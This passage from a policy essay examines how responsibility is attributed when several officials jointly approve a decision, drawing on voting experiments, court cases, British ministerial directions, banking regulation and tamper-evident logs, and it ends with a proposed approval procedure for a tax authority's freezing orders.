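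| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 4.27 |

Bartling and colleagues use "pivotal" in a different sense, for the voter who completes the majority. Receivers took an average of 2.12 points from that voter, 1.72 from the other voter who had supported the unequal division while the result was still open, and 0.86 from a third voter who supported it after it already had a majority.

The extra punishment for the voter who completed the majority was fairly small, and it was clear only when that person voted last. Having voted for the unequal division while the vote could still affect the outcome predicted punishment better than having completed the majority. Receivers also punished failed attempts. When the first voter chose the unequal division and the other two outvoted him, he lost 1.33 points on average.

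A later study from Hamburg, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, could not replicate the extra punishment for the voter who completed the majority. It found that punishment depended on how unkind the decision was. Together, the two experiments suggest that people punish those who vote for a harmful outcome, and may punish the deciding voter somewhat more.

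Some of the voters in Zurich seem to have expected this. Of the 72 voters, 43 consistently chose the unequal division when they voted last and the others had split. But nine of those 43 voted for the equal division when they were second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one, leaving the deciding vote to the third voter. After deductions, second voters in this position earned more on average if they voted for the equal division (7.75 points) than if they completed the majority for the unequal one (7.10 points).

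An official on a majority panel could do the same by refusing an order he wants issued, if he expects a colleague who votes later to approve it. His recorded refusal would make him look like the honest member. He cannot do this under a unanimity rule, because his refusal would stop the order.

### Blaming the proposer

Experiments by Duch and colleagues suggest that the head of enforcement who requested the freeze would receive more blame than the lawyer who signs it second, even though the lawyer completes the decision. When the division was unfair and recipients knew who had proposed it, most of them focused their blame on the proposer. Only about 20 percent considered how many votes each member held.

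In one version, the five members held 53, 29, 10, 6 and 2 percent of the votes. Duch and colleagues estimate that when the five kept £20, the member with 2 percent received about a fifth of the punishment if he had proposed the division and almost none if he had not. The member with 53 percent received nearly all of the punishment when he made the proposal and about 85 percent when someone else did.

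Recipients therefore considered who had the most votes as well as who made the proposal, but they did not add a penalty for the power to block a proposal. They punished the largest member steadily more as his share of the votes rose, with no jump when it passed 50 percent. *Pivotal decision making agenda power and collective responsibility attribution* (2024) likewise reports that people looked mainly at the proposer and the member with the most votes, and paid little attention to vetoes.

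Recipients might have focused on the proposer because the rules gave him unusual leverage. If the group rejected three proposals in a row, nobody received anything, so the other members had a reason to accept even a greedy division. Duch and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 24 participants. In some rounds, a rejected proposal led to an equal division instead, which removed the proposer's leverage. Recipients still punished him about as much as before, and they punished him even when the group rejected his selfish proposal.

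In a third experiment, 1,004 people in Britain guessed how five people had divided £30 between an animal shelter and a soup kitchen. They expected the result to be closer to what the proposer wanted, although they had no reason to be angry with him. Recipients in the earlier experiments may therefore have punished the proposer because they thought he had the most influence. Duch and colleagues also suggest that people see making a proposal as an action and failing to veto it as an omission, and judge omissions less severely.

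This would matter for joint authorization, because the second approver's main power is a veto. If the public sees the freeze as the head of enforcement's project, the lawyer may receive little blame even though he could have stopped it. But recipients in the first experiment knew only that a majority had approved the division, not how each member had voted. A published signature makes the lawyer's approval look much more like an action.

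### Responsible for the result, or wrong to approve it

In punishment experiments, people's choices reflect anger and the cost of punishing as well as judgements about responsibility. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum asked 208 Americans directly how responsible individual committee members were for a result. The committees had three or five members and voted on policies identified only by number. Across 170 situations, the researchers varied the votes, the number needed to pass the policy, and whether each member belonged to the party that supported it.

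Participants gave higher ratings to voters who were closer to being pivotal, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts. But the ratings varied less than the formula predicts. On a five-member committee where one approval is enough, an approver's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/5 if everyone else approves too. In the statistical model that Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted to the ratings, this difference lowers a member's rating by only about 12 points out of 100.

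The model also gives lower ratings to people who vote the same way as everyone else. Going from one approval to five lowers the rating by about 22 points for this reason, in addition to the 12. Replacing the any-one rule with a unanimity rule would remove the 12-point reduction, because all five approvals would be pivotal, but the 22-point reduction would remain because the officials would still all have voted the same way. An official who approves an order together with all her colleagues may therefore seem less responsible than one who approves it alone, even when her approval was just as necessary.

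These policies were neither good nor bad, so the ratings measure responsibility for an outcome, not blame. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) compared a vote to change the font of government documents with a vote to introduce corporal punishment in schools. Participants held members much more responsible for the font change when their votes were closer to being pivotal. The estimated effect was about a quarter as large for corporal punishment, and the data were also compatible with no effect.

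A separate group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. The average rating was 88.6 out of 100 and did not depend on whether the member's vote was pivotal or superfluous.

In another experiment, Langenhoff and colleagues asked each of 50 participants about both responsibility and wrongness, using 24 scenarios. Responsibility ratings followed the importance of the vote about as closely for bad policies as for neutral ones, so the weaker effect for corporal punishment may not be general. But wrongness ratings again depended almost entirely on how bad the policy was.

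If an inquiry into the freeze asks how responsible the lawyer was for the shopkeeper's loss, he can therefore appear less responsible by pointing to colleagues whose votes made his own unnecessary. This should not help him much if the inquiry asks how wrong it was to approve the order.

### Handing the decision to someone else, or to a machine

A minister can also try to escape blame by letting someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had one person either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or pass the choice to another person. Those who stood to lose could punish either one. Delegating shifted the blame to the person who made the final choice, and many people delegated.

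Duch and colleagues describe a measure that Bartling and Fischbacher proposed for such cases, which assigns most responsibility to the person whose action most raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a freeze before the minister acts. If she sends the file to a lawyer who approves half of such orders, she raises the chance by 10 percentage points, and his approval raises it by another 50. If she picks a lawyer who approves 90 percent, she raises it by 50 points and he adds only 10. On this measure, she cannot shift most of the blame by choosing someone she expects to agree. But the public can judge her this way only if it knows how the lawyer usually decides.

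Delegating to a machine may shift even more blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which people avoided punishment for harming others more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which people blame the human operator for a machine's failure. The difference may be in who is visible, since Feier and colleagues studied the person who handed over the task, while Elish focused on the operator closest to the accident. At the tax authority, a minister who orders the software to find "high-risk taxpayers" could escape blame while the lawyer who signs its orders receives too much.

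An official who shares a decision with a machine may feel as responsible as one who shares it with another person. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had people divide money jointly with either another person or a computer, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. The experiment predates today's AI systems, which can write a persuasive case for the order they recommend, and people may judge someone who followed such advice differently.

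### The leather-spray directors

A defendant who tells a court "My vote was not decisive" is making an argument about causation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument on 6 July 1990, in a case about a company that made leather spray. From late 1980, the company received reports that customers had fallen ill after using its sprays, some with dangerous fluid in the lungs. At a special meeting in May 1981, the managing directors unanimously decided against a recall. The company kept selling the sprays, and more people fell ill.

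A recall required a joint decision, so each director could argue that the others would have outvoted him. If the court had asked only whether the injuries would have happened without that director's vote, it might have had to acquit every one of them. It avoided this result in two ways:

1. For the sprays the company sold after the meeting, the court treated the directors as joint perpetrators. Each was answerable for what they had decided and done together.
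2. For the sprays already in shops and homes, each director had a duty to do what he reasonably could to bring about a recall. A director who failed to do so helped to cause the lack of a recall, even if his colleagues would have rejected his proposal.

The court reasoned that every director could otherwise escape liability by pointing to the others' equally unlawful conduct. Braham and van Hees similarly hold that a member of a group can be responsible for taking part in a harm he could not have prevented alone.

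The judgment does not make every member of a board guilty. A director who argued for a recall and was outvoted would have done his duty, and the court still needed proof that each defendant had acted intentionally or negligently. By the same reasoning, a tax official could not defend an abusive freeze by saying that the panel had a majority without his vote, but a lawyer deceived by a forged file could still use that deception as a defense.

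### How far this reaches public officials

German criminal law applies to officials as well as company directors. In 2002, the same court used similar reasoning about members of the Politburo, the ruling committee of East Germany's communist party, who had failed to act against the killing of people fleeing across the border. They could not escape responsibility by saying that the rest of the committee would have ignored them. But East Germany no longer existed by then, and its own prosecutors would have been very unlikely to charge its rulers. Even if a country's law allows courts to punish every official who approved an abuse, someone has to bring the case. In Robodebt, for instance, investigators named officials whom nobody prosecuted.

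Claims for money usually work differently. Under Article 34 of Germany's constitution, the state generally pays for harm that officials cause by breaching their duties, and it can recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This makes the shopkeeper more likely to receive compensation, because the state can afford to pay, but it also means that officials who were merely careless pay nothing.

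In the United States, qualified immunity protects most officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. A second approval can strengthen this defence. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), police had searched a woman's home for guns and gang material under a warrant that her family said was far too broad. The Supreme Court granted the officers immunity, partly because their superiors and a prosecutor had reviewed the application before a magistrate approved it, which supported the officers' claim that they had reasonably thought the warrant was valid. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that an unreasonable search does not become reasonable because several officials wrongly approved it.

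The majority's reasoning makes sense for an honest officer who asks a lawyer to check his work. But it also means several careless approvals can protect everyone involved, since each official can cite the others' approval as evidence that he acted reasonably. The leather-spray directors could not use their colleagues' agreement this way. A head of enforcement who forged the evidence should not be able to either, because approval from a colleague he deceived does not show that he acted in good faith.

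Qualified immunity does not prevent criminal prosecution. But the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Officials who approve an order alongside a president do not share this immunity, though the president can pardon them for federal crimes.

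### Whether each approver gets a share or the whole

The law treats compensation and punishment differently. If three people wrongfully cause a loss of 30,000 euros, many legal systems let the victim claim the full amount from any of them, but she cannot collect it three times. In contrast, a court can give each of three murderers the prison sentence it would have given one acting alone. Hamilton's claim that censure weighs less on each member of a group assumes that public blame works more like compensation.

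The totals in the Zurich experiment seem to support him. Receivers took about 4.2 points from the voters altogether, whether two or three had supported the unequal division. But no receiver could take more than 7 points, and taking 7 cost no more than taking 1, so a receiver who wanted to punish two voters as harshly as possible had nothing left for a third. Duch and colleagues set a similar limit of 30 points, so neither experiment can show whether people regard blame itself as a fixed amount.

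In the first experiment of *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2022), 1,002 Americans read stories about someone acting alone or with others and rated how much punishment that person deserved. In one story, a climber notices that a friend's harness is faulty, straps her in anyway and lets her fall to her death. In the group version, three people do this together. Participants recommended somewhat less punishment for a group member than for a person acting alone when the death was intentional or accidental, but not when an attempted murder failed.

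Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people think each member of a group did less to cause the harm, not that each had a less guilty mind. An approver would therefore benefit less from sharing the decision when the abusive order never takes effect. The earlier evidence they review is mixed. One study of court records found that judges sentenced lone offenders more harshly than group offenders for comparable crimes, but an experiment with hypothetical robberies did not confirm this difference.

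In the second experiment, 752 participants judged less serious wrongs, such as breaking someone's leg. On a 100-point scale, they recommended about 3 points less punishment for a person who had acted in a group than for one who had acted alone. For harmful acts, the reduction was about 6 points when Keshmirian and colleagues looked only at the first set of stories each participant read. These reductions are much smaller than they would be if people divided a fixed amount of punishment equally among the culprits. Someone who deserved 60 points for acting alone would then deserve 20 as one of three, a reduction of 40.

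The stories did not make clear whether each person's help was necessary. Keshmirian and colleagues note that people generally hold group members more responsible when each member's help was necessary, so the reduction in blame might be even smaller under a unanimity rule. Reporters have limited space and prosecutors have limited time, so they may pursue one approver and neglect the others, much as the receivers in Zurich had to ration their points. But people who know what each approver did can blame each of them almost as much as they would blame someone who acted alone.

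## Rules that keep several approvers and make each answerable

To make two approvers answerable, an authority must record what each did without weakening either one's check on the other. It could avoid the problem by letting one official control the decision, as the elected-dictatorship theorem suggests, but then nobody could veto an abusive order.

Thompson recommends that governments specify which individuals are responsible for which decisions, and give them the independence and information they need to do the job. He admits the irony that this often means adding people. In his view, the added people don't recreate the problem of many hands if oversight is their only task and they have no interest that conflicts with it.

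### Separate written approvals

Two officials who discuss a file before deciding can talk each other into approving it, as pairs did in the Munich bribery experiment, and afterwards neither may know what he would have done alone. Separate approval prevents this by having each official read the file and submit a yes or no, with reasons, before seeing his colleague's answer. The software then reveals both answers together.

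The reasons matter because a signature, even in a register like the one in Massachusetts, doesn't show what the official knew. Suppose the lawyer writes, "The bank statements on pages 30 to 44 show €80,000 of undeclared income." An investigator can check those pages. The lawyer has an honest excuse if they contain a good forgery, but if they contain a floor plan of the shop, he plainly did not read them.

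*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on how people respond to having to justify themselves. People tended to think more carefully if they knew before deciding that they would have to explain how they had decided, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. People who learned only after committing themselves that they would have to explain tended to defend what they had done. The authority should therefore ask for reasons when the decision is made, not after a complaint. The head of enforcement is a poor audience for the lawyer's reasons, because the lawyer knows which answer the head of enforcement wants.

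This remedy slows approval, and officials may learn to paste in stock phrases, so the form should ask for page numbers and facts. It can also tempt an official to approve a bad order to please the minister while hoping that a colleague will refuse. The authority can discourage this by keeping every approval on file, even when a colleague stopped the order, and treating improper approvals as misconduct.

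### One owner, with vetoes outside his command

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) notes that workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, and none had overall authority. Joint authorization can produce the same gap on a small scale when one official vouches for the evidence and another for the law, but no one vouches for the motive.

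Naming one official to answer for the whole action fills that gap. The head of enforcement, for example, would answer for the freezing order, including why he chose this shopkeeper and how quickly he lifted the freeze once he learned of a mistake. The lawyer would still answer for his own approval.

An official who is answerable for a job also needs the power to do it. The 9/11 Commission proposed a national intelligence director who would be personally responsible for coordinating the American intelligence agencies. According to Thompson, the director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff.

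The officials who hold the vetoes should work outside the owner's command, since a veto gives little protection if its holder isn't independent. The agency that regulated drilling in the Gulf also had the job of promoting it. Thompson thinks the promotion would probably have overshadowed the regulation even if the agency hadn't been corrupt. The government later split the agency into three parts.

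His discussion of the 2007 financial crisis suggests a way to choose the veto holder. Investment banks selected and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing clients. The US Senate adopted an amendment under which an independent board would have assigned an agency to each new issue. The banks would still have paid, but they could not have shopped around for a favourable rating. Congress dropped the amendment from the final law, so the example provides no evidence that the design works. A tax authority could copy it by having a separate office assign the lawyer.

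Independence can leave approvers less informed, since Thompson points out that overseers learn much of what they know from friends inside the organisation. A lawyer from another ministry may be harder to influence but slower to notice that a file looks odd. Naming an owner could also make him a scapegoat, since observers already tend to blame the proposer most. The rules must therefore state that an approver cannot pass his own responsibility to the owner.

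### Objections that make the minister sign

British government departments have a procedure for the case in which an official objects and a minister wants to go ahead. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant), who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the officer has to consider whether a significant proposal passes four tests:

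- **Regularity:** it has a legal basis and the necessary authority from Parliament and the Treasury.
- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct and Parliament's expectations.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time.

If a proposal fails a test and nobody can fix it, the officer must ask the minister for a written direction before proceeding. Once the minister gives it, the officer follows it, and the minister answers for the decision. The officer promptly sends the papers to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and a Treasury official. The officer also publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy, but the same people receive copies even then.

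Under this procedure, a minister who has signed a direction can't say that nobody warned her, as Scott Morrison could over Robodebt, and the official can prove that he objected. In early 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Catherine Little, sought a direction from the prime minister, on propriety and value-for-money grounds, about the terms of the outgoing cabinet secretary's departure (*Letter from Cat Little CB*). The prime minister gave the direction, and the Cabinet Office published both letters, with each side's reasons, on 16 February (*Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction*, 2026).

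Ministers rarely issue directions. They issued 104 between 1990 and April 2024, about three a year, and roughly a quarter of those came in 2020–22. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) lists seven for 2018, five for 2019 and 19 for 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, compared the 2020 figure with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has entries for every year from 2018 to 2026 but none for 2011 to 2014.

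The true number may be higher. A Treasury minister said in an answer of 2 March 2026 that the government does not publish information on confidential directions (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

As with refusals by judges, a low number of directions can mean that ministers rarely propose anything improper, that they back down when an official mentions a direction, or that officials are afraid to ask for one. Prospect's *No minister* observes that nobody knows how many directions skilful persuasion has avoided. It adds that asking for one may limit a permanent secretary's career, while ministers rarely seem to suffer. *Directions overview*, a guide to the British civil service, quotes a 2016 National Audit Office report that accounting officers "appear to lack confidence to challenge Ministers" over feasibility and value for money. However, the Institute for Government's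 *One direction* found that ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons. One covered £500 for flights to Croatia so that a father could attend the trial of the men accused of murdering his son, a British serviceman.

The most famous use of the procedure came in 1991, when Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's overseas aid department, objected to paying for the Pergau Dam in Malaysia because it was a bad use of aid money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him in writing to proceed. After auditors reported on the project, a campaign group challenged the funding, and in 1994 the High Court ruled it unlawful. The written objection made it clear that Hurd was responsible for the decision, but it did not stop the payment.

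A ministerial direction is therefore a poor substitute for a veto where the danger is abuse. HM Treasury says that a direction does not permit unlawful action or make an improper act proper. But the accounting officer judges spending, and the rules tell him to follow a direction "without further ado". If a minister could override the lawyer in the same way, she could freeze the shopkeeper's accounts by signing a letter, which the shopkeeper might never see if she kept it confidential. An override is safer when it covers only disputes about policy, such as whether a lawful freeze is worth the harm to a firm's employees.

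### Statements of responsibility in British banks

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of his or her responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of these responsibilities so that regulators can look for gaps. If two people share a responsibility, regulators by default treat each as answerable for all of it.

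When a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it changed the law before the regime began, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not.

In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, about 95 percent of survey respondents said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and the survey had no comparison group of similar banks without the regime.

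Regulators have fined few managers under Britain's Senior Managers Regime. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. They found that he had relied too easily on assurances from the bank's main supplier and had not done enough to make sure it was ready. A lawyer who accepts a software company's assurance that its summaries are complete could make the same mistake.

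Such statements would counter the excuse "It's not my job" in government, since each official would have agreed in advance what the job was. They also produce paperwork, and managers may put more effort into proving that they took reasonable steps than into taking them. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators consulted on reducing the burden. Enforcement would also be harder in a tax authority than in a bank, because an outside regulator enforces the regime for banks, whereas officials who abuse state power may have friends in whatever body is supposed to discipline them.

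### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

Every remedy so far depends on records, and the people those records incriminate might want to change them. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, its accounting system. In 2019, a High Court judge found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, had been able to alter branch accounts remotely without the managers' knowledge. If insiders can change a log, it may hide a culprit or, worse, incriminate an innocent person.

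A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. The software calculates the hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

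Suppose someone alters entry 40 to remove the lawyer's approval. The hash of entry 40 changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator could recalculate them all to make the log look consistent, so the authority sends the latest hash to an outside inspector every evening. The altered chain will no longer match the hash the inspector holds. The inspector can't learn anything about the taxpayers from the hash and doesn't need their files.

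Website security provides some evidence that such logs can expose wrongdoing. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site, so a false certificate could help an impostor. Many companies that issue certificates record them in public logs built on the same principle. In September 2015, Google discovered from these logs that Symantec, a security company, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. The discovery depended on Google checking the logs. If nobody inspects the tax authority's log, even a perfect record of an abusive freeze may go unnoticed for years.

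For an AI system, the log should contain the exact instruction, who gave it, the software version, the documents the system used and the summary that each approver saw. Without the summary, an investigator cannot tell whether the lawyer ignored a warning or never received one. The log should also record changes to the software's standing instructions, because the head of enforcement could change them to leave facts out of every summary.

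The mathematics protects log entries only after someone has made them. It can't detect a false reason, an unrecorded conversation or an approval that an assistant entered with his boss's password. Detailed logs also collect sensitive personal data, which an official could search for material against his opponents.

### Whether a record silences dissent

The main objection to all this recording is that people may be less willing to disagree when others can find out. If the lawyer fears for his reputation, he may approve a file he would have questioned in private.

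Bauke Visser and Otto Swank explain one reason for this in *On Committees of Experts* (2007). In their model, committee members want to make a good decision but also want outsiders to think them competent. Competent people tend to reach the same correct answer, so public disagreement suggests that at least one member got it wrong. Members who disagreed in private therefore have a reason to appear united in public.

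Two reviewers look more competent to an outsider if they settle their differences before anyone sees them. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of being competent. A competent reviewer is always right, and an incompetent one guesses and is right half the time, so each reviewer is right 75 percent of the time. They agree in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of cases. If they agree, an outsider who never learns the right answer should put each reviewer's chance of being competent at 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625, or 60 percent. If they disagree, that chance falls to 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.375, or 33 percent.

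The US Federal Reserve provided a natural test. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help prepare the minutes. Most members did not know the staff kept transcripts. The transcripts' existence became public in the autumn of 1993, and the committee agreed to publish them about five years after each meeting. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew outsiders would read their words.

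In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether members disagreed aloud with the interest rate that chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. Formal votes would have been a poor guide, because members often objected in discussion and then voted with the chairman. Members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993.

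Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. They used software that sorts words into topics to analyse what members discussed under Greenspan. They compared how newer and experienced members changed after 1993, because newcomers had more reason to worry about their reputations. The newcomers covered more topics and referred to more data when they discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. But they took less part in the debate about what to do.

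Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how much the topics a member raised turned up later in colleagues' remarks. The newcomers became more influential, so the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the loss of open debate. This measure is indirect, since an influential member can still be wrong. Neither study shows whether the committee set better interest rates.

The Federal Reserve published its members' votes before 1993, so the transcripts provide evidence about publishing discussions and much less about publishing signed decisions. A tax authority can record each official's answer and reasons without transcribing every conversation, but it will then miss some of the pressure officials put on each other.

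Dissent also works differently under a unanimity rule. A Federal Reserve member who objects and is outvoted doesn't change that day's decision, but a lawyer who refuses to sign stops the freeze. If publicity makes him afraid to refuse, the shopkeeper loses her main protection. However, publicity may also make him afraid to approve, because an official who signs an order against a government critic has more to fear from later readers than one who favoured the wrong interest rate.

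Delaying publication is a common compromise, but the Federal Reserve's five-year delay did not prevent the drop in spoken dissent, perhaps because members expected to still care about their reputations after five years. A delay also weakens public censure, because the minister who wanted the freeze may have left office by the time voters read about it.

Disclosing refusals to an inspector seems better. The inspector immediately sees everything, including disagreements, while the public sees only the approvals of issued orders. A lawyer can then refuse without a newspaper presenting it as a revolt, but cannot approve in secret. The British rule on confidential directions already works a little like this, because auditors and committee chairs receive papers that the public does not.

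The inspector has to be independent and knowledgeable, and someone then has to watch the inspector. Thompson warns that adding layers of overseers can duplicate work at each level and continue without end. He prefers to give a higher body a different task, as with the proposed board that would have assigned rating agencies without reviewing each rating. The inspector should therefore examine samples of past orders and have no vote on current ones. Otherwise he becomes a third approver, and the other two can rely on him to catch their mistakes.

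### What current rules and proposals record

Recent government rules on AI adopt parts of these remedies. The two-person check on face recognition in the EU's AI Act comes closest to joint authorization. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify the people who verified each match, but not to record their reasons. Users of the system must keep its logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. That minimum is much shorter than the eleven years between Mark Withnell's deception over Robodebt and the finding against him.

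In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, someone who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. These requirements apply to the system as a whole, so nobody has to sign for each action it later takes. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, where abuse could be especially serious.

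The US Senate committee's defence bill would require targeting records that could help investigators learn why an autonomous weapon struck a particular building, but not why three officials approved the weapon. The Department of Homeland Security's new waiver rule makes attribution easier in one respect, because a single officer answers for each waiver, but it gives nobody else a veto.

### A freezing order under new rules

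The imagined tax authority could combine the remedies in the following procedure:

1. **The head of enforcement requests one specific order.** He names the accounts, cites the evidence by page and explains why he chose this taxpayer. He is the owner and answers for the order until it ends.
2. **A separate office assigns the lawyer at random.** The lawyer works outside the enforcement branch, and the head of enforcement has no say in his pay, appraisal or replacement.
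3. **The lawyer receives the original file as well as the software's summary.** He also sees a list of the head of enforcement's last 20 orders, which could reveal that many of the targets support the same newspaper. He may refuse if he has not had enough time.
4. **They discuss the file only in writing.** The lawyer can ask what an entry means, and the log keeps both the question and the answer.
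5. **Each submits a decision with reasons before seeing the other's.** The software cannot send the order without both approvals, and no administrator can switch that requirement off alone.
6. **A refusal over law, evidence or motive is final.** If new facts emerge, the request returns to the same lawyer with his earlier refusal attached.
7. **The minister can override only an objection to the policy.** If the lawyer considers a freeze lawful but thinks it would needlessly bankrupt a firm with 40 employees, she may order it in writing with her reasons. The inspector and parliament's audit committee receive a copy the same day.
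8. **In an emergency, the head of enforcement can freeze accounts alone for 48 hours.** The freeze then ends automatically unless the lawyer has approved it, and he cannot repeat it on the same facts.
9. **The order names everyone who approved it.** The shopkeeper receives it as soon as the freeze takes effect, with an address for appeals.
10. **The inspector receives the log's latest hash every evening.** She re-examines a random sample of approved files, adds test files with known faults and can compel officials to answer questions. She also checks whether lawyers who refuse orders later lose promotions.

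Suppose the head of enforcement now tries to freeze the shopkeeper's accounts because of her donations. He can't pick a friendly lawyer, and he has to put a false reason in writing. If he invents convincing evidence, the lawyer may still approve the order. But the shopkeeper will have both names that day, and an investigator will know which official supplied the evidence and which pages the lawyer said he had read. The investigator will still have to find out whether the lawyer suspected anything.

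The procedure would be expensive. If the authority makes 3,000 requests a year and a lawyer spends two hours on each, the reviews take 6,000 hours. That would occupy four full-time lawyers working 1,500 hours a year each, and the authority would also have to pay for the inspector. Some lawful freezes will also arrive after the taxpayer has moved the money. The authority could reserve the full procedure for orders that would cut off someone's income or close a business, and use a quicker check for small sums, as long as the head of enforcement does not decide which orders count as small.
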